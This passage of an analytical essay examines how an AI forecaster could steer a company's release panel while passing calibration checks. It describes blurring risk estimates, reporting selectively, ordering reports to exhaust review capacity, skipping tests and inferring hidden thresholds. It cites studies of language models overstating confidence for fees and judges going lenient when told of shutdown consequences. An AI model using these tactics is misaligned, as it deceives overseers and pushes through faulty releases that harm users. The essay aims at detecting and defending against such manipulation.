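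Economists call this kind of influence Bayesian persuasion, after a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. In their model, a sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal in each case, and a rational receiver who knows the rule acts on the message. The sender can gain by choosing how much to reveal, without saying anything false. The commitment is a strong assumption, because a sender who has seen the case may want to break the rule. Jain and Perchet show that a calibration check can replace the commitment. The most a forecaster can gain while passing the check equals what the sender gains in the 2011 model.

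They apply this to a financial website that forecasts whether a market will be in a good state. The true chance each day is either 5% or 95%. The site benefits from a reputation for precise forecasts, but users spend more time on it when the forecasts are vague. For some balances of the two, the best strategy that keeps it calibrated is to publish only 15% and 85%. To keep the 15% forecast calibrated, the site publishes it on eight-ninths of the 5% days and one-ninth of the 95% days. On some days when the site knows the market will almost certainly be good, it therefore publishes 15%. An AI company that earns more when people keep asking questions has a similar incentive to be vague.

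Passing a calibration check doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything. Jain and Perchet cite a 1998 proof by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster can produce calibrated forecasts for any sequence of events without knowing the process behind it. Knowledge helps a forecaster steer the decision, because an informed forecaster can choose which cases to group under the same forecast.

The panel may do worse if it ignores the stated numbers and learns from results. Suppose it keeps releasing versions after a given report as long as doing so has been beneficial on average. The AI could report "4%" accurately for 100 versions, then start reporting it for versions with a 14% risk. The share of faulty versions among those labeled "4%" wouldn't reach 10% until the AI had used the label for 150 of the riskier ones, which would add 60 to the panel's loss. Jain and Perchet construct a similar case in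 which the forecaster gains more than it could if it had to pass a calibration check. The panel can limit the damage by checking recent reports separately.

### Decision calibration doesn't prevent it either

The 9% reports are also decision calibrated, as are the reports of any AI that always gives the average rate. The panel still gets some protection, because it could not do better with these reports by choosing a different threshold.

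But many ways of reporting are decision-calibrated, and Tang and colleagues let the forecaster choose among them. Their algorithm uses past data to find the decision-calibrated reports that best serve the forecaster's goals. With a single listener, it does about as well as a persuader who knows exactly how the risks are distributed and has the same kinds of report to choose from. So the AI's developer could steer the panel with enough past cases, even without knowing the exact distribution of risks.

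Tang and colleagues have benign uses in mind. A government might forecast growing conditions in a way that leads farmers to plant a wider range of crops, or an electricity company might forecast strain on the grid in a way that encourages people to save power. The forecaster has still decided what other people should do, as when it alters numbers to offset misreading. But unlike those altered numbers, these forecasts would match the outcomes, so a check of the record wouldn't reveal the adjustment.

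Real checks also have to tolerate small errors, which an AI can exploit near a threshold. If every version has a 10.2% risk and the AI reports 9.8%, no realistic amount of data would reveal the error, and the AI gets every release it favours. The panel loses only 0.02 per version, much less than it loses from the blurred 9%.

### Choosing what to send, and when

An AI could skip the test that tells the two kinds of version apart. Its honest estimate would then be 9%, and the panel would make the same decisions as if the AI had calculated 4% and 14% and hidden them. An AI that controls the order of its tests can get the same result by running that test last and reporting before the test has finished.

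The AI could also choose which versions to report on. Suppose the company releases any version that the AI doesn't warn about. The AI reports a 4% chance of a fault for each version in the safer half and sends nothing for the rest. Every number it sends is accurate, but the company still releases the riskier half. A check would catch this only if the company counted silence as a report, because it would then find that 14% of the versions without a report were faulty.

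Even if an AI reports everything truthfully, the order of its reports can steer a panel that has limited time or staff. Suppose the company can rework only ten versions a month. Early in the month, the AI sends reports on ten versions with an 11% risk, and the panel delays them all. Then it sends reports on ten versions with a 40% risk. The company has no capacity left to rework these, so it releases them. The expected loss is 44.9. If the panel had seen all twenty reports together, it would have delayed the 40% versions and released the others, for an expected loss of 15.9. The company could prevent this by having the AI submit its reports in batches.

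The wording around a number matters too. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with clinical decisions, based on questions from the American medical licensing exam, in which a language model's phrasing could change people's final decisions even though the evidence stayed the same.

### Do language models shade their reports?

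There is some direct evidence that AI systems overstate their confidence when they have something to gain. In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), a language model played an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task. The researchers told the model its true chance of success on each task, so any overstatement couldn't come from misjudging its ability. Given a choice between reporting high or low confidence, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and on 98% of those where its chances were good.

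Part of their explanation is mathematical. In their model, a user who believes the agent is always honest attributes its failures to bad luck, so the agent loses nothing by overstating its chances, and honest reporting can't last. The release panel has a similar weakness. It should be patient after a single leak, but that patience would also protect an AI that skews its numbers.

The language model would have done better by bluffing more. In situations where the theory predicts that it would always claim high confidence, it did so on only about 72% of the hard tasks. It apparently underestimated how readily the user would accept its offer, so a model that understands its user better might bluff more.

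Arghal and colleagues also gave the model real multiple-choice maths questions, without telling it its chance of being right. It was overconfident by 9.6 percentage points on average when they simply asked for its confidence, and by 19.2 points when it stood to earn a fee. With the fee, its confidence was also a worse guide to which answers were right.

| | Asked directly | Earning a fee |
|---|---|---|
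| Average confidence minus accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Share right when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty for wrong answers increased. But unlike the fee, that penalty gave a model no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

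In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge whether 1,520 AI responses were safe. They sometimes told the models that low scores would cause the judged AI to be retrained or shut down, or that high scores would lead to its wide use. On two sets of safety tests, these statements cut the share of responses judged unsafe by about 3 points on average. In the most extreme case, the share fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. One of the models wrote out its reasoning, and a keyword search of 4,560 of its judgments found no mention of the consequences.

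The models had no stake of their own in these verdicts. The effect wasn't uniform, since they became stricter in 14 of 72 comparisons. On average, they also became more lenient when told that high scores would get the judged AI released to millions of people, though that seems a better reason to be strict. This looks more like general leniency than a plan to influence the decision. It still suggests that a company shouldn't tell its AI that a high number will get a colleague's work rejected.

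None of these experiments tested whether a model would make its forecasts vaguer to stay calibrated. The model that earned a fee overstated its confidence, which an ordinary calibration check would catch.

### Scoring resolution as well as calibration

The Brier score already rewards precise reports over vague ones. In the example, an AI that reports 4% and 14% has an expected score of 0.0794, which is better than the 0.0819 for an AI that reports 9% every time. But the company won't know that 0.0794 was possible unless it has something to compare the AI with. It would be suspicious of an AI that always reports the same number, but might not notice one that makes only some of its reports vague.

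A score also gives the AI only a weak incentive to report accurately if it gains something from the decision. Reporting *p* when the risk is *q* worsens the expected Brier score by (*p* − *q*)², so reporting just under 10% for a version with a 14% risk worsens it by only about 0.0016. If the AI values a release more than that, it will understate the risk. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a weather forecaster who advises a mayor on whether to hold a ceremony in the park. The forecaster is related to the owner of the banquet hall that the mayor would hire if it rained.

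Boutilier proposes compensating the forecaster for decisions it doesn't like. If the AI values a release as much as a 0.0025 improvement in its Brier score, the company could improve the AI's score by 0.0025 for every delay, so that the AI has no reason to prefer either decision. This requires the company to know how much the AI values a release. Boutilier shows that if the company knows this only roughly, there are limits on how far the forecasts will stray from the AI's beliefs and how much the decisions will suffer. A developer may be able to simply remove any reward for releases from the AI's training.

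Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, would let the AI shade its reports and have the panel adjust its release threshold to compensate. Suppose again that a release is worth 0.0025 to the AI, so it will shift its report by up to 5 percentage points to get one. If the panel releases only versions reported at 5% or less, the AI will report 5% for a version with a 9% risk. It won't do so for a version with an 11% risk, because a 6-point shift would worsen its score by 0.0036, more than the release is worth. The panel therefore releases exactly the versions with a risk below 10%.

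This is clever, but it depends on knowing how much a release is worth to the AI. If it is actually worth 0.01, versions with risks up to 15% will get through. If it is worth more than that, no bar will work, since even reporting 0% for a version with a 10% risk worsens the score by only 0.01. The reports also stop being calibrated, so another panel with a different threshold can't use them.

Scoring can even give a neutral AI a reason to steer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example in which a forecaster who cares only about its score pushes the decision-maker into the worse action. Something similar could happen to the panel. Suppose a version has a 5% risk, and rewriting it would lower the risk to 1%. If the company scores the AI only on the version that goes out, its expected score is 0.0475 for the original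 and 0.0099 for the rewrite, where lower is better. If the AI reports 15% for the original, the panel delays it, and nobody finds out that the 15% was wrong. The panel's expected loss rises from 0.45 to 0.95. To discourage this, the company could fully test a random sample of the versions the panel holds back and score the AI on those too.

### Comparing independent forecasters

A second AI from another developer could show the company what a more precise forecaster would have reported. If it reports 14% where the first reports 9%, the panel can ask why before anyone learns the outcome. Judging which AI forecasts better from outcomes alone would take a long time. In the example, it would take about 500 versions for the difference between their average Brier scores to reach twice its standard error.

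The second AI helps only if it doesn't share the first one's incentives or blind spots. If their developers trained both to please customers, they may be vague about the same cases, and if neither has a test of the login system, both may honestly report 9%.

The company can also look for differences that the AI ignored. If it suspects that changes to the login system are riskier, it can split the versions rated at 9% into those with login changes and those without. If login changes separate the riskier half from the safer half, about 14 of every 100 versions with them would be faulty, compared with about 4 of every 100 without. This takes far fewer cases than comparing scores, but someone has to guess which feature matters.

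### Requiring the evidence behind the number

A panel that distrusts the AI might treat 9% as 12%. It would then delay every version, which is worse than releasing them all. Neither scepticism nor relabelling the AI's numbers can recover a distinction the AI has left out.

Arghal and colleagues estimated how much this matters in their game. A user who took the model's reports at face value lost 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the model shaded its reports could recover only 29% of that loss. The rest came from high-confidence reports that covered both easy and hard tasks, because even a fully informed user couldn't tell which tasks were which. These figures are calculated for a perfectly rational user, so real people would probably do worse.

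Requiring the AI to list the results of every test can restore the missing distinction between versions, because the panel or a separate program can then see that half of them failed a login check and half passed. This is a better response to suspected blurring than asking for a longer explanation, which gives the AI more room to persuade.

The company should choose the tests and their order itself, and require a result for each one, including "not run". Otherwise the AI can select the evidence just as it could select the cases. The results won't reveal a risk that none of the tests covers, and someone needs the time and skill to read them.

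### Hiding the threshold

The 9% report works because the AI knows, or can guess, that the panel's threshold is above 9%. If the threshold were 7%, the panel would delay every version, and the AI could have gotten half of them released by reporting 4% and 14%. With any threshold between 4% and 14%, candid reports get half the versions released, while reporting 9% gets either all or none released. So an AI trying to get as many versions released as possible will report 9% for every version only if it thinks the threshold is more likely than not to be above 9%.

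Hiding the threshold has little downside when a separate program does the comparison after the AI has reported. It also fits Boutilier's scheme, because he shows that the forecaster doesn't need to know the decision rule beforehand as long as it can verify the decision afterwards. But the AI may work out the threshold from past decisions. If it sees that the panel released the versions rated at 9% and delayed those rated at 11%, it knows roughly where the threshold is. The company would have to hide past decisions too, and even then an AI that knows what the software does might guess the threshold fairly accurately.

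The AI can also use the threshold legitimately, to decide which versions need more testing. A version with an estimated risk of 9% deserves more testing if the panel's threshold is 10% than if it is 50%, because another test is more likely to change the decision. The company could instead give the threshold to a separate program that requests the extra tests, and have the AI estimate the risk from the results. That program would have some power to steer the decision, but people could inspect its rule for requesting tests more easily than a language model's reasons for reporting 9%.
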